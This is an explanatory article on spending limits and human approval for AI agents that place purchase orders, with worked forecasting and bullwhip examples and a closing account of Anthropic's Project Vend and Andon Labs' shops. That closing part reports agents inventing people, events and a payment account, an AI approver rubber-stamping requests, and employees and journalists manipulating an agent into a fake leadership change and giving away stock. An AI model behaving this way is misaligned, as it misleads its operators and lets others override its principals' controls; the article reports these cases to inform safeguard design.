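# Spending limits and approvals for AI agents that issue purchase orders, and how temporary demand is mistaken for a trend

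## What a purchase order commits a company to, and who may issue one

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a series of tasks through other software. Companies now use agents to read purchase requests, look for suppliers and compare bids, and some also let them issue the purchase order. *The Enforceability of Unsigned Purchase Orders and Legal Challenges in Commercial Transactions*, from the law firm Holland & Hart, describes a purchase order as a document from buyer to seller that gives the types, quantities and agreed prices of what the buyer wants. Once the supplier accepts it, the buyer normally has to take the goods and pay for them.

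Companies restrain AI agents that issue purchase orders mainly with spending limits and approval thresholds. A spending limit caps what an agent may commit, per order or over a period. An approval threshold requires a person to approve an order before it goes out if the order exceeds a set value or meets some other condition. Where to set either depends on how ordering systems come to buy too much. One well-known way is by mistaking a brief rise in demand for a lasting one.

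### From request to payment

Suppose a chain of hardware shops wants 500 electric heaters at $40 each. A shop manager files a request. Someone with enough authority approves the $20,000, and the purchasing department sends the supplier a purchase order. The next day the supplier emails a promise to ship. Six weeks later the heaters reach the warehouse, where staff count them and log a receipt. The invoice arrives with the goods and is due in thirty days, so the company pays about ten weeks after the order.

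The company took on the debt on the second day, when the supplier accepted the order. Until the supplier accepts, a purchase order is only an offer, and the buyer can ordinarily withdraw it. After that, the buyer can cancel only with the supplier's consent or under a clause in the contract that allows it. In the United States, the rule for goods comes from the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that the states enact. Under New York's version, which the New York State Senate publishes as *Offer and Acceptance in Formation of Contract*, a seller can accept an order for prompt shipment either by promptly promising to ship or by shipping. Acceptance requires neither a signature nor an invoice. Even shipping the wrong goods counts as acceptance, unless the seller tells the buyer in good time that the shipment is only an accommodation. Courts do enforce such orders. *Are Purchase Orders Enforceable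 Contracts?*, published by Virginia Business Litigation Lawyer, describes a dispute over Spanish dolomite in which a federal court in Norfolk concluded that the purchase orders reflected an enforceable contract.

Practice varies around this point. US federal buyers work under a rule headed *Obtaining contractor acceptance and modifying purchase orders*: a contracting officer who wants a binding contract before work starts must get the contractor's acceptance in writing. Sometimes the supplier's confirmation changes the terms. Guidance from the University of Washington explains that under the common law, which in the US generally covers services, such a reply is a counteroffer that replaces the original order, and a buyer who then takes delivery and pays will probably end up with the supplier's terms. The university tells its buyers to object expressly. An agent that sends orders and never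 checks the confirmations would miss this entirely. And if the supplier's software confirms orders automatically, the stage at which the buyer can still withdraw may last a few seconds. (Whether a company must honour an order its software placed by mistake is a separate legal question, for a later section.)

A commitment is money that a company is bound to pay for orders it has placed, whether or not it has paid yet. In the heater example, the company pays ten weeks after it commits the money. An agent that repeated the $20,000 order every Monday would place ten orders, worth $200,000 in total, before the first payment fell due, and the bank balance would not reflect any of them until then.

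A limit that applies only at payment comes too late to prevent over-ordering. *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say*, published by PYMNTS, describes such a control at Coupa, a company that sells purchasing software. Coupa's agent prepared 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million in its first five weeks in production, and a person or a separate system had to approve the release before any money moved. That is a sensible guard against paying the wrong supplier or paying twice. But if the company has ordered and received the goods, it still owes the money when it refuses to release the payment, and the refusal makes it a late payer.

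### Controls designed around human buyers

Some people think companies' existing purchasing controls will mostly carry over to agents. Activant Capital, an investment firm, points out that businesses have bought programmatically since the 1990s through electronic data interchange (a standard way for companies' computers to exchange orders). It argues that approval matrices, purchasing cards and invoice matching already supply much of what designers of consumer payment agents are now inventing. This is partly right, but the older software mostly followed reordering rules that a person had written, while an agent may choose the product, the quantity and when to buy. Each of the ordinary controls also depends on some fact about human buyers that may not hold for agents.

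Delegated authority gives each rank a maximum order value. A shop manager might sign for up to $5,000 and a regional manager for up to $50,000. The cap applies to each order separately, so it limits total spending only because people place few orders. An agent with a shop manager's limit could spend $200,000 by sending forty orders in a minute. A shop manager would need a while to place that many, and somebody in purchasing would probably notice.

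Buyers still seem to think of spending limits mostly per order. In a 2026 survey by the software company Levelpath, reported in Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Supply Chain Leaders Struggle to Keep up With AI Spend Control*, 14% of buyers would let an agent make purchases under $1,000, and another 20% would allow purchases under $10,000 with appropriate controls. Only 6% chose the budget-based option, which would allow any purchase within pre-approved budget parameters. A cap of $1,000 per order does not limit total spending if nothing limits the number of orders.

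Separating the requester from the approver works because they have different interests. The shop manager wants heaters, while the approver answers for the budget and has no particular interest in buying them. This assumes that the approver judges independently and has time to do so. If one agent files the request and a second agent running on the same model approves it, both may make the same mistake from the same wrong sales figure. A human approver who reads five requests a day carefully will not have time to read three hundred with the same care.

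A budget check compares a new order with what remains of the department's budget, so it is only as accurate as the company's records, which lag. GrubMarket, which sells software to food distributors, says that slow manual entry can leave purchasing, sales and warehouse staff without current cost and inventory figures, as EconoTimes reports in *GrubMarket Adds AI Agent to Draft Food Distributors’ Purchase Orders* (2026). A human buyer who sent an order on Friday afternoon still remembers it on Monday, even if nobody has entered it, but an agent that starts each session afresh has only the records. The check therefore has to count an agent's order against the budget when the order goes out, not when the invoice arrives.

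The last control, three-way matching, compares the purchase order, the warehouse receipt and the invoice before the company pays. SAP's *Agentic AI can help CPOs automate work, cut costs* gives an example in which agents do much of this work. When a supplier complains about a late invoice, the agents check that the goods arrived, that the invoice is eligible and that nobody has already paid it. Matching catches suppliers who bill for goods they never sent, but it doesn't check whether the order was sensible. If the agent orders 5,000 heaters when the shops needed 500, and the supplier delivers and bills for all 5,000, the three documents still match.

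All four controls depend on a named buyer who could lose their job. Nobody can discipline an agent, and Romano (2026) notes in *From Automation to Autonomy* that AI cannot assume accountability for a poor decision. The usual remedy is to tie the agent to a person. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to name the people responsible for their agents and to keep records of what the agents do, according to Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026). The same article cites Matt Garman, chief executive of the cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS), who wrote in November 2026 that an agent working for an employee should have at most that employee's permissions, and who expects many jobs to call for narrower ones. Narrower permissions matter in purchasing because a $5,000 signing limit that suits a person placing three orders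 a week is far too generous for a program that can place thousands.

### Drafting, sending after approval, sending alone

How much this matters depends on what the agent may do by itself. At the lowest grade of authority, it drafts an order and a person sends it. At the next grade, the agent sends the order, but only after a person approves it. At the highest grade, it sends orders alone, within limits the company has set. *Scaling Agentic AI in Tech Procurement*, by the consultancy BCG, divides agents in technology purchasing into nearly the same groups: those that only make recommendations, those whose work people approve before it takes effect, and those that act independently within boundaries. One agent can have different grades of authority for different orders, for instance sending small ones alone and holding larger ones for approval.

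GrubMarket's agent, announced on 10 November 2026, belongs to the drafting grade. It takes vendor invoices and receipts as photos, PDFs, spreadsheets or plain text, identifies the products, quantities and costs, matches them to the distributor's catalogue and prepares a purchase order. Staff can review the draft before they create the order in the distributor's main records system. The announcement contained no accuracy results. Suppliers usually issue invoices and receipts after they have accepted an order, so in some cases staff may be reviewing a purchase that already binds the distributor.

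AWS Marketplace, Amazon's online shop for business software, now supports both of the higher grades. *AWS Marketplace Lets AI Agents Buy Software* (Haranas, 2026) describes a conversational checkout that ends with a human confirmation. It also describes agents that buy selected products directly and charge them to the customer's existing AWS bill, under the budgets and controls the finance team already uses. Companies can give an agent a budget for certain products and write rules for which purchases go to a person (Shao, *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously*, 2026). Matt Yanchyshyn, the AWS vice president in charge of the shop, told Shao that the buyer is responsible for setting those guardrails.

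Yanchyshyn argues for the highest grade because it is faster. An agent building a website needs a sign-in service, and the manager who asked for the website may not know which one to choose. Yanchyshyn would let the agent start a free trial, perhaps pay for a month, and build a working prototype. The argument seems right for such a purchase, since the company would lose at most a month's fee. It is weaker for an order of 500 heaters, which the company cannot stop paying for next month. Yet vendors also sell agents that place stock orders. Peak's *Rebuy Agent* watches stock levels, negotiates with suppliers and issues purchase orders by itself. A person steps in only when an order falls outside set guardrails.

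Advice on how much purchasing to leave to agents is not fully settled. Romano recommends keeping human approval for supplier awards, contractual commitments and significant purchases. Taken literally, that rules out the highest grade, because every accepted purchase order is a contractual commitment, however small. Bill Fitzgerald of the compliance company Vanta, whom Shao also interviewed, expects agents to take over small, high-volume purchases completely while people stay involved in deals of seven figures and up. Practice is probably heading that way, though a per-order limit restrains spending least when purchases are small and frequent.

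### How far companies have gone

The surveys count different things, and most come from firms that sell purchasing software or advice. The best general figure comes from The Hackett Group (2026), a consultancy, which reported in March that 43% of purchasing organisations were actively pursuing AI deployment, nearly double the share a year earlier, and that 12% had deployed it at large scale. These figures cover all kinds of AI, much of it used to manage contracts and analyse spending. For agents, a sheet from the software vendor JAGGAER quotes 56% from Hackett's 2026 study, but that includes pilots.

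The nearest substitute for a count of companies whose agents send purchase orders on their own is a survey of 240 senior purchasing leaders. The research firm Foundry ran it in January and February for the vendor Zycus. *Most Procurement AI Investments Are Stalling* (Jain, 2026) reports that 82% of them were open to agents negotiating purchases on their behalf and 6% were already using agents this way. The early adopters include very large companies. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone run AI negotiators whose terms are binding, according to *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (PYMNTS, 2026).

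Few companies have fully defined when AI may act alone and when a person must approve. Gibson (2026) reports in *Cost is where AI delivers the least value in procurement* that only 18% had done so in a survey by the research firm Gartner, the lowest score among the seven kinds of preparation it covered. Gartner surveyed 213 purchasing executives in March and April 2026, all at organisations with at least $500 million in annual revenue. In research that the vendor Ivalua (2026) published with Ardent Partners, 63% called manual approval of critical decisions non-negotiable, but 34% had no formal AI governance.

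### Ordering before demand is known

An agent that restocks shelves has to order before anyone can know what customers will want. The lead time, which is the delay between placing an order and receiving the goods, is six weeks for the heaters. During that time the shops sell from what they have, and the goods on the way are easy to overlook. Buyers therefore track the inventory position, which is stock on hand plus stock on order, minus orders owed to customers. With 300 heaters in the warehouse, 500 on order and 100 promised to customers, the position is 700. Someone who looks only at the warehouse sees 300 and may reorder heaters that are already on the way.

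Suppose the shops normally sell 100 heaters a week, and one week they sell 200. Perhaps a cold snap caused a temporary spike, and sales will drop back to 100 when the weather turns. Or perhaps a rival chain closed and its customers came over, causing a lasting shift in average demand, in which case sales may stay near 200. Over a six-week lead time, the company would need roughly 600 heaters if the rise is a spike and 1,200 if it is a lasting shift, a difference of $24,000. The first week's sales record is the same in both cases. A few more weeks of sales would show which it is, but because new stock takes six weeks to arrive, a company that waits risks empty shelves if the shift is real.

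## How an ordering rule turns one busy week into a large order

Ordering software usually updates a demand forecast every week and orders from it, without waiting for evidence that a rise in sales will last. A common method, the order-up-to rule, orders enough to bring the inventory position up to a target based on forecast demand.

Suppose a shop sells 100 units a week of a product that costs it $50 each, and deliveries take four weeks. The target is four weeks of forecast demand, or 400 units, with no safety stock (spare units held in case demand beats the forecast). In a normal week customers take 100 units, the inventory position falls to 300, and the rule orders 100 units for $5,000. Then customers ask for 300 units in one week, and demand returns to 100 the week after and stays there. If the shop runs out, customers wait for a delivery.

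### From 300 units of demand to an order for 540

The size of the order after the busy week depends on how the software forecasts demand. According to *A Single-Item Inventory Model for a Non-Stationary Demand Process* (Graves, 1997), many textbooks recommend exponential smoothing for single products. This method calculates the new forecast as a weighted average of the latest week's demand and the old forecast. With a weight of 0.3 on the latest week, the forecast after the busy week is 0.3 × 300 + 0.7 × 100 = 160 units. The target rises from 400 to 640. Since the inventory position has dropped to 100, the rule orders 540 units, which cost $27,000.

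Of those 540 units, 300 replace what customers asked for. The other 240 are added because the forecast rose by 60 units a week and the target covers four weeks. In Graves's version of the rule, the order equals the latest demand plus the product of the lead time and the change in the forecast. Here that is 300 + 4 × (160 − 100) = 540.

A week later demand is back at 100 and the forecast falls to 142, so the order is 100 + 4 × (142 − 160) = 28 units. The next three orders are about 50, 65 and 75, and these small orders eventually cancel out the extra 240. But the supplier has already accepted the order for 540, which arrives four weeks after the busy week. The shop hands over the 200 units it still owes, serves that week's customers, and has 240 units left, worth $12,000. It has 168 left a week later and 118 the week after that. This leftover stock is a nuisance if the product keeps, but much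 of it may be a loss if the product is fresh food, or heaters in March.

The rule in this example counts goods already on order. A buyer who overlooked them would also order too much, but the later orders help distinguish the two faults. Orders shrink almost at once after a misread spike, while a buyer who overlooks goods on order keeps placing large orders until the goods arrive.

Many forecasting programs also add a trend term, which estimates how fast demand is growing and projects that growth forward. This makes the order in the example larger. The smoothed level has risen by 60, from 100 to 160. If the program puts a weight of 0.2 on that change, it estimates a slope of 12 units a week. Its forecasts for the next four weeks are then 172, 184, 196 and 208, which add up to a target of 760. The order is 660 units, or $33,000. Even after demand returns to 100 the following week, the slope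 is still about 8 units a week, so the program keeps forecasting growth.

### How much of a surprise to believe

If the busy week was a temporary spike, the right order was 300 units, enough to restore the inventory position to 400. If demand had shifted lastingly to 300 a week, the shop needed a target of 1,200 and an order of 1,100. The rule ordered 540 units, which is 30% of the way from 300 to 1,100, because the smoothing weight is 0.3. Choosing the weight therefore amounts to guessing what share of any unexpected change in demand will last.

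In *Notes on forecasting with moving averages*, Nau describes the two extremes. One forecast is the average of all values so far. With a year of history, that average would barely move after the busy week, and the order would be about 315. The other forecast uses only the latest value, which gives an order of 1,100. In *The Bullwhip Effect*, Chen, Drezner and colleagues put the usual smoothing weight at 0.3 or below.

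A better statistical test would not distinguish a temporary rise from a lasting one in the first week. *Joint Estimation of Model Parameters and Outlier Effects in Time Series* (Chen and Liu, 1993) shows how to estimate the size of four kinds of disturbance, including a one-off spike, a permanent shift, and a temporary change that fades gradually. When the disturbance is in the last observation of a series, all four estimates equal the forecast error, which is 200 in the example whatever the cause. A second week helps a great deal. Demand near 100 would point to a spike and demand near 300 to a shift, while about 240 would fit a change that fades at the rate Chen and Liu recommend assuming. Only information from outside the sales series, such as a weather report or news of a rival's closure, could identify the kind of disturbance sooner.

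What a forecaster can do is choose the weight that works best on average. The standard result goes back to the economist John Muth. In 1960 he asked when it was optimal to estimate a household's lasting income from an exponentially weighted sum of its past income, as Milton Friedman had done. Lang (1987), in *Herman Wold on Optimal Properties of Exponentially Weighed Forecasts*, restates the set-up and shows that Wold's doctoral thesis of 1938 already contained the answer. Applied to sales, Muth's assumption is that demand consists of a level that drifts by a random amount each week, plus noise that lasts for one week only. Let q be the variance of the lasting changes divided by the variance of the noise. The best smoothing weight is then

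(√(q² + 4q) − q) / 2.

The weight is close to zero when q is close to zero, because almost every surprise is then noise, and it approaches one when q is very large. A company can estimate q from its own sales records. When noise raises sales one week, they usually fall back the next, so successive week-to-week changes tend to have opposite signs. Under Muth's assumptions, the correlation between these changes is −1/(q + 2), which is about −0.48 when q is 0.1 and −0.33 when q is 1.

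The table applies the formula to the busy week.

| q | Best weight | Order after the busy week | Units too many if demand returns to 100 | Units too few if demand stays at 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 376 | 76 | 724 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 516 | 216 | 584 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 794 | 494 | 306 |

The example's weight of 0.3 is right when q is about 0.13. Even with the best weight, a company will order too much after a brief spike and too little after a lasting increase in demand.

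Muth's result also assumes that the level of demand moves a little every week, which doesn't fit the example very well. If sales normally stay within ten units of 100, a week at 300 probably reflects some particular event, and next week's demand will be near 100 or near 300. A forecast of 160, between the two, is unlikely to be right. The ratio q may also change over time. Shephard (2013), in *Martingale unobserved component models*, allows for this, so the weight on new data can change too. However, his method runs a thousand or more filters in parallel, and he applied it to inflation, which is quite different from reordering stock for a shop.

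Real systems usually also hold safety stock, which a spike can inflate for longer than it inflates the forecast. Ledolter found in *The effect of additive outliers on the forecasts from ARIMA models* that an isolated spike hardly affects the forecast unless it occurs shortly before the forecast is made. The spike does raise the estimate of how unpredictable demand is, so software that sizes safety stock from past forecast errors may keep holding extra units after the forecast has recovered.

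### How the swing grows on its way to the factory

The shop's supplier often has to forecast demand from the shop's orders alone. Suppose a wholesaler normally sells this shop 100 units a week, also waits four weeks for deliveries, and uses the same rule with the same weight. The order for 540 raises the wholesaler's forecast from 100 to 232, so the wholesaler orders 540 + 4 × 132 = 1,068 units from the factory. Customer demand for 200 extra units in one week has led to a factory order for 968 extra units.

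This increase in order swings from retailer to wholesaler to factory is called the bullwhip effect. The name comes from Procter & Gamble, whose executives noticed the effect in orders for Pampers. Babies used diapers at a steady rate, but distributors' orders varied a surprising amount, and the company's own orders to its suppliers varied even more.

Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, explain the effect by starting from a retailer that doesn't cause it. This retailer makes no use of past demand in forecasting. Its supplier never runs short and always delivers after the same delay, placing an order has no fixed cost, and the price never changes. The best policy is then a fixed target, and each order simply equals the previous period's demand. Lee and colleagues get their four causes by dropping these conditions one at a time:

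- Demand signal processing: the retailer uses recent demand to forecast, takes a surge as a sign of high future demand, and orders extra. This is what happened in the shop.
- The rationing game: buyers who expect a shortage order more than they need, because the supplier will share out what it has in proportion to orders.
- Order batching: if each order has a fixed cost, buyers save up their needs. A customer who orders once a month sends the supplier a spike and then nothing for weeks.
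- Price variations: buyers stock up when the price is low and stop buying when it goes back up.

The management scholar John Sterman attributed the swings in the Beer Game, a classroom simulation of a supply chain, to players who disregard goods they have already ordered. Lee and colleagues agree that this is part of the cause, but argue that rational players who know little about demand would also amplify it, and more so when deliveries are slow. The difference matters for AI agents because a better model may account for goods already ordered but will still have a four-week lead time and only one week of evidence. The same four causes appear in the background to the experiments in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026).

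The size of the effect can be calculated for simple cases. Chen and colleagues take a retailer that forecasts with a moving average, which is the plain average of the last p weeks. Suppose each week's demand is independent of the week before, so that a busy week carries no information about the next. If the target covers L weeks, the variance of the retailer's orders is at least

1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

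times the variance of demand. With L = 4 and p = 8 that is 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. Variance is a squared measure, so the typical swing grows by a factor of about 1.6.

In the formula, the latest week's demand has a weight of 1 + L/p because it counts once to replace the goods sold and L/p times through the forecast. The week that has just dropped out of the average has a weight of −L/p. In the shop, an eight-week average would give an order of 1.5 × 300 − 0.5 × 100 = 400 after the busy week. Orders would then stay at 100 for seven weeks. In the eighth week, the busy week would drop out of the average and the order would fall to zero, even though demand was still 100.

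Michna (2014), in *The Bullwhip Effect in the AR(1) Demand Structure*, derives the same expression as an exact value for a retailer with no safety stock, and notes that the effect disappears as the averaging period grows very long. For exponential smoothing with a weight of 0.3 and L = 4, Chen and colleagues' version of the formula gives a ratio of about 5.1, compared with exactly 1 for a retailer with a fixed target.

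Chen and colleagues, Graves, and Lee and colleagues all allow negative orders, which means the retailer can return unwanted goods at no cost. This assumption makes the ordering rules look better than they are, although Chen and colleagues report simulations in which it made little difference. In the shop, however, a smoothing weight above about 0.35 would produce a negative order in the week after the spike, and a supplier who has accepted a purchase order has no duty to take the goods back.

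### When the sales record itself is wrong

So far the figure of 300 has been an accurate measure of what customers wanted, but such figures often aren't. *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (1997), an article for managers by Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, collects cases in which companies' orders bore little relation to consumption.

Promotions are the most familiar source of this problem. Discounts lead customers to buy some goods early, so quieter weeks follow the busy one while customers use up what they bought. Estimates from the 1990s classed 80% of transactions between grocery manufacturers and distributors as buying ahead of need. Lee and colleagues describe a soup maker whose shipments to distributors varied far more than shop sales. Bristol-Myers Squibb's trade deals reportedly led its distributors to stock up heavily in one quarter. In a later quarter, its sales grew by 5% instead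 of the 13% investors expected, and shareholders sued.

The soup maker had partly caused its own swings by changing its prices, and an ordering agent that also sets prices could do the same. By the week when the shop's surplus of 240 units arrives, the forecast has fallen to about 121. The agent cuts the price to clear the stock, and customers buy 250 units. If the software records this as ordinary demand, the forecast jumps to 159 and the rule orders 405 units, replacing at full cost most of the surplus the agent just sold at a discount.

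Duplicate orders mislead suppliers in particular. During perceived shortages of memory chips in the 1980s, computer makers placed the same order with several suppliers, bought from whichever delivered first and cancelled the others. When Hewlett-Packard rationed its LaserJet III printer, its managers couldn't tell real demand from resellers' attempts to get a larger share. After the rationing ended, many resellers cancelled their orders, and Hewlett-Packard lost millions of dollars on excess stock and unneeded capacity. Cisco received duplicate orders on a larger scale in 2001. An agent that takes orders from business customers should therefore treat an order as weaker evidence of demand than a sale to the final user, especially while goods are scarce.

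Stockouts distort the sales record in the opposite direction. *AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a set of inventory tests for language models, includes a seller who loses any demand above the stock on hand. If customers want 300 units and the shelf holds 100, the till records 100, so a lasting rise in demand could go unnoticed for weeks. If the shelf is empty for a whole week, recorded sales are zero and the forecast falls from 100 to 70, so the shop orders less even though it has run out.

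### What the remedies cost when the rise is real

Shorter lead times reduce the problem without losing sales. If deliveries took one week and the target covered one week, the order after the busy week would be 300 + 60 = 360 units.

Lee and colleagues also recommend that retailers share their sales data with suppliers, so that a factory can forecast from what shoppers buy. In Graves's model, however, the supplier gains nothing from seeing customers' demand, because he assumes that it knows the shop's ordering rule and can work out the sales from the orders. That assumption seems too strong for most supply chains, where orders also reflect discounts, batches and fear of shortages. A supplier who could see sales of 100, 300 and 100 would have good reason to doubt the order for 540.

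Other remedies limit how much orders grow after an unexpected rise in demand, but each can lead to lost sales if the rise lasts.

Cause labels give the reason for an unusual week, such as a promotion, one customer's bulk purchase or a cold snap. If the extra 200 units are labelled as a one-off, the forecast stays at 100 and the order is 300. Labels add information that the sales figures don't contain. In a companion paper, *Forecasting time series with outliers* (1993), Chen and Liu conclude that their statistical procedures may be unable to identify a disturbance near the end of a series, and they suggest this as a reason to combine forecasts with human judgement. But a label can be wrong or only partly right. If the promotion wins customers who go on buying 80 units a week, the shop needs a target of 720, but its target stays at 400.

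Outlier handling automatically limits the influence of extreme weeks. A crude version caps any week at 150 units before updating the forecast. After the busy week, the forecast is 115 and the order is 360. But if demand has moved to 300, the capped forecast can never pass 150. The target then stops at 600, leaving the shop 600 units short of what it needs until somebody lifts the cap. Chen and Liu's procedure avoids this by testing every week for each kind of disturbance, removing the effects it finds, re-estimating the model and repeating. It can therefore reclassify an apparent spike as a shift when data from later weeks support that.

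Change detection keeps the old forecast until there is strong evidence of a new level, then switches completely. Suppose the software waits for three weeks in a row of demand above 200 and then resets the forecast to their average. A single busy week leads to an order of 300 and no surplus. If demand stays at 300, the shop orders 300 in each of the first two weeks and 1,100 in the third. Exponential smoothing raises the forecast sooner but takes longer to reach the new level. Under either method, the shop has a backlog of 800 units by the end of the fourth week, because nothing ordered since the rise has arrived. With smoothing, the backlog falls to 560 units in the fifth week, 392 in the sixth and 274 in the seventh. With change detection, it stays at 800 through the sixth week and disappears in the seventh. A shop whose customers are patient may prefer change detection. The detector would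 also be slow to react to gradual growth, which can continue for a long time without crossing the threshold.

The simplest remedy is to wait for more data before changing the target, and meanwhile reorder only what customers buy. If the shift in demand is real and customers won't wait, each week of delay loses about 200 sales, or $4,000 at a profit of $20 a unit. That may well be more than it costs to store 240 surplus units until they sell. But if the goods spoil and the shop has to throw the 240 units away, it loses $12,000 and would have done better to wait a week or two, even at the risk of losing sales.

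## Shops and a café run by AI agents

An order-up-to rule follows a formula, so a company can calculate in advance how much it will over-order after a busy week. Unless someone gives it a formula, an agent that runs on a language model decides each purchase from the instructions, messages and notes it has at that moment. It can buy the wrong things for reasons that have little to do with forecasting. Some of the best-known examples come from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety and has put agents in charge of a small office shop, a store in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm.

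### The office shop and the tungsten cubes

In spring 2025 Anthropic had its language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, as an agent nicknamed Claudius. Andon Labs had already built Vending-Bench, a test in which language models run a simulated vending machine business, and the two companies wanted to try the same thing with real goods. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout.

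Claudius could search the web for products, email wholesalers, keep notes, change prices at the checkout and talk to customers on Slack. Its emails didn't reach real wholesalers. Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling Claudius, and Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves for an hourly fee.

The instructions for Claudius included a starting balance and a warning that it would go bankrupt if the balance fell below zero. They also set a rough order limit. Claudius was not to order much more than would fit, which was about 10 items per slot in the machine and about 30 of each product in the storeroom. The limit applied to quantity regardless of price, so thirty blocks of expensive metal counted the same as thirty bags of crisps. It was only a sentence in the instructions, and Anthropic mentions no software that would have blocked a larger order.

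Then an employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a metal so dense that even a small cube is surprisingly heavy. Other employees joined in, and Claudius began to stock what it called specialty metal items. It quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost, sold some for less than it had paid, and gave one away. The steepest fall in Anthropic's chart of the shop's net value came when Claudius bought a lot of cubes that it then sold at a loss. The shop lost money over the month, but Anthropic's text includes no dollar figure for that loss or for the loss on the cubes.

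The cubes come closest to a misread rise in demand among the purchases by Andon Labs' agents. A joke set off a run of orders, and the agent, Claudius, turned the cubes into a product line. But the losses Anthropic describes came from the price, and it doesn't describe a surplus of unwanted cubes. If a cube costs $100 and the shop sells it for $80, ten cubes lose $200 even if they all sell within the hour, and a perfect forecast of demand wouldn't make those sales profitable. The low price also makes the sales record a poor guide to demand at a profitable price, because people who buy at $80 might not buy at $130. Claudius never found out how many cubes it could sell at a profit.

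Interest in the cubes also lasted longer than a passing joke would. They stayed on sale in the second phase of the project, and a specialist agent made a profit on some types. Making a profit became much easier once Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could put logos on the cubes itself. The evidence therefore points more to careless pricing than to misread demand.

Claudius handled ordinary restocking competently, tracking its stock and reordering when products ran low, but its commercial judgement was much weaker. When one customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It raised a price in response to high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit. When an employee pointed out that almost all its customers qualified for its 25% employee discount, it announced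 a plan to abolish discount codes but was offering them again within days.

That relapse may have been partly a memory problem. The shop's full history would not have fitted in the context window, the limited amount of text a language model can process at once. Anthropic gave Claudius note-taking tools for this reason, but still found learning and memory to be substantial challenges. Claudius also described events that had never happened. It reported a conversation about restocking with Sarah, a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, and claimed to have signed a contract in person at the family's home address in *The Simpsons*. For a while it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. An agent with these faults may buy the same goods twice, or leave a shelf empty because it wrongly treats an order as already placed.

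In the first phase, an employee suggested that Claudius take pre-orders for unusual items, and Claudius announced a "Custom Concierge" service. A shop that buys only what customers have already ordered doesn't have to guess whether a craze will last, but it still has to charge enough and make sure customers pay.

### An AI chief executive as approver

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) covers the following months. Anthropic moved Claudius to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and added more machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

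Anthropic counts mandatory procedures among the changes that helped most. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius now had to use its research tools to check the price and delivery time before answering. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. The inventory system always showed what Claudius had paid for each item, which addressed the mistake behind the tungsten losses. Payment links let it collect a customer's money before ordering the goods.

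Anthropic did not give Claudius a way to pay suppliers, so that it would always check with a person before buying anything. The improved results therefore come from an agent whose purchases needed human approval, and they are weak evidence about agents that send orders without it. It is also hard to tell how much each change contributed, because Anthropic kept adjusting the set-up throughout, and it notes that its employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals.

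The most ambitious addition was a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. It set Claudius targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and said in one message that all financial decisions needed its approval and that every price had to leave a margin of at least 50%. After it arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half.

Seymour Cash was a lenient approver, though. It rejected more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to go easy on customers but granted about eight times as many, an approval rate of roughly 89%. Discounts fell, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, which suggests that many of the approved requests were not sensible. A refund gives up all the revenue from a sale, while a discount gives up only part of it. Anthropic concluded that the business may have started making money despite having Seymour Cash as its chief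 executive.

Anthropic's explanation is that the two agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many of the same blind spots. The approval statistics cover discounts, refunds and credits, and Anthropic doesn't report how Seymour Cash handled ordinary purchases. Still, a model that tends to grant customers' requests may also tend to approve another agent's purchase requests.

Seymour Cash was also unreliable at arithmetic. In one motivational message, it reported revenue of $2,649.20 towards a quarterly target of $15,000, and a remaining gap of $12,287.25. The correct gap was $12,350.80. The $63.55 error did no harm in that message, but a budget check depends on the same kind of subtraction, which ordinary software does reliably.

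The worst approval Anthropic describes began when an employee asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour Cash enthusiastically drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. The employee would buy the onions elsewhere in January, and the shop would pay the difference if the price had gone up. Another employee then told the agents that a 1958 US law bans such contracts, and Seymour Cash cancelled the plan.

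A spending limit might have let this contract through because it looks like a $260 purchase, but the shop's possible loss had no upper bound. If onions had risen to $2 a pound, the shop would have owed 400 × $1.35 = $540 and received no onions. To catch such a deal, an approval threshold has to depend on the kind of contract as well as its value.

Claudius could also be wrong about who was in charge. During a vote on the new chief executive's name, an employee persuaded it, without any evidence, that a whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg". The episode ended with Claudius announcing that a staff member called Mihir had been elected chief executive, and the project's overseers had to step in. An agent that can be persuaded to recognise a new boss can also be persuaded to accept that boss's approval of an order, so the list of approvers needs to be stored where neither customers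 nor the agent can change it.

Anthropic later gave Claudius to Wall Street Journal journalists for further testing. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that the journalists manipulated the agent into giving away its entire inventory and that the business went bankrupt. No limit on purchase orders would have prevented this, because the losses came from giving goods away.

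### Andon Market's candles and toilet covers

Andon Labs' next business was Andon Market, a store that opened in April 2026 in Cow Hollow, an upscale district of San Francisco. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026), Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, picked the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and recruited the staff. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna took on two full-time workers, whom Andon Labs formally employs.

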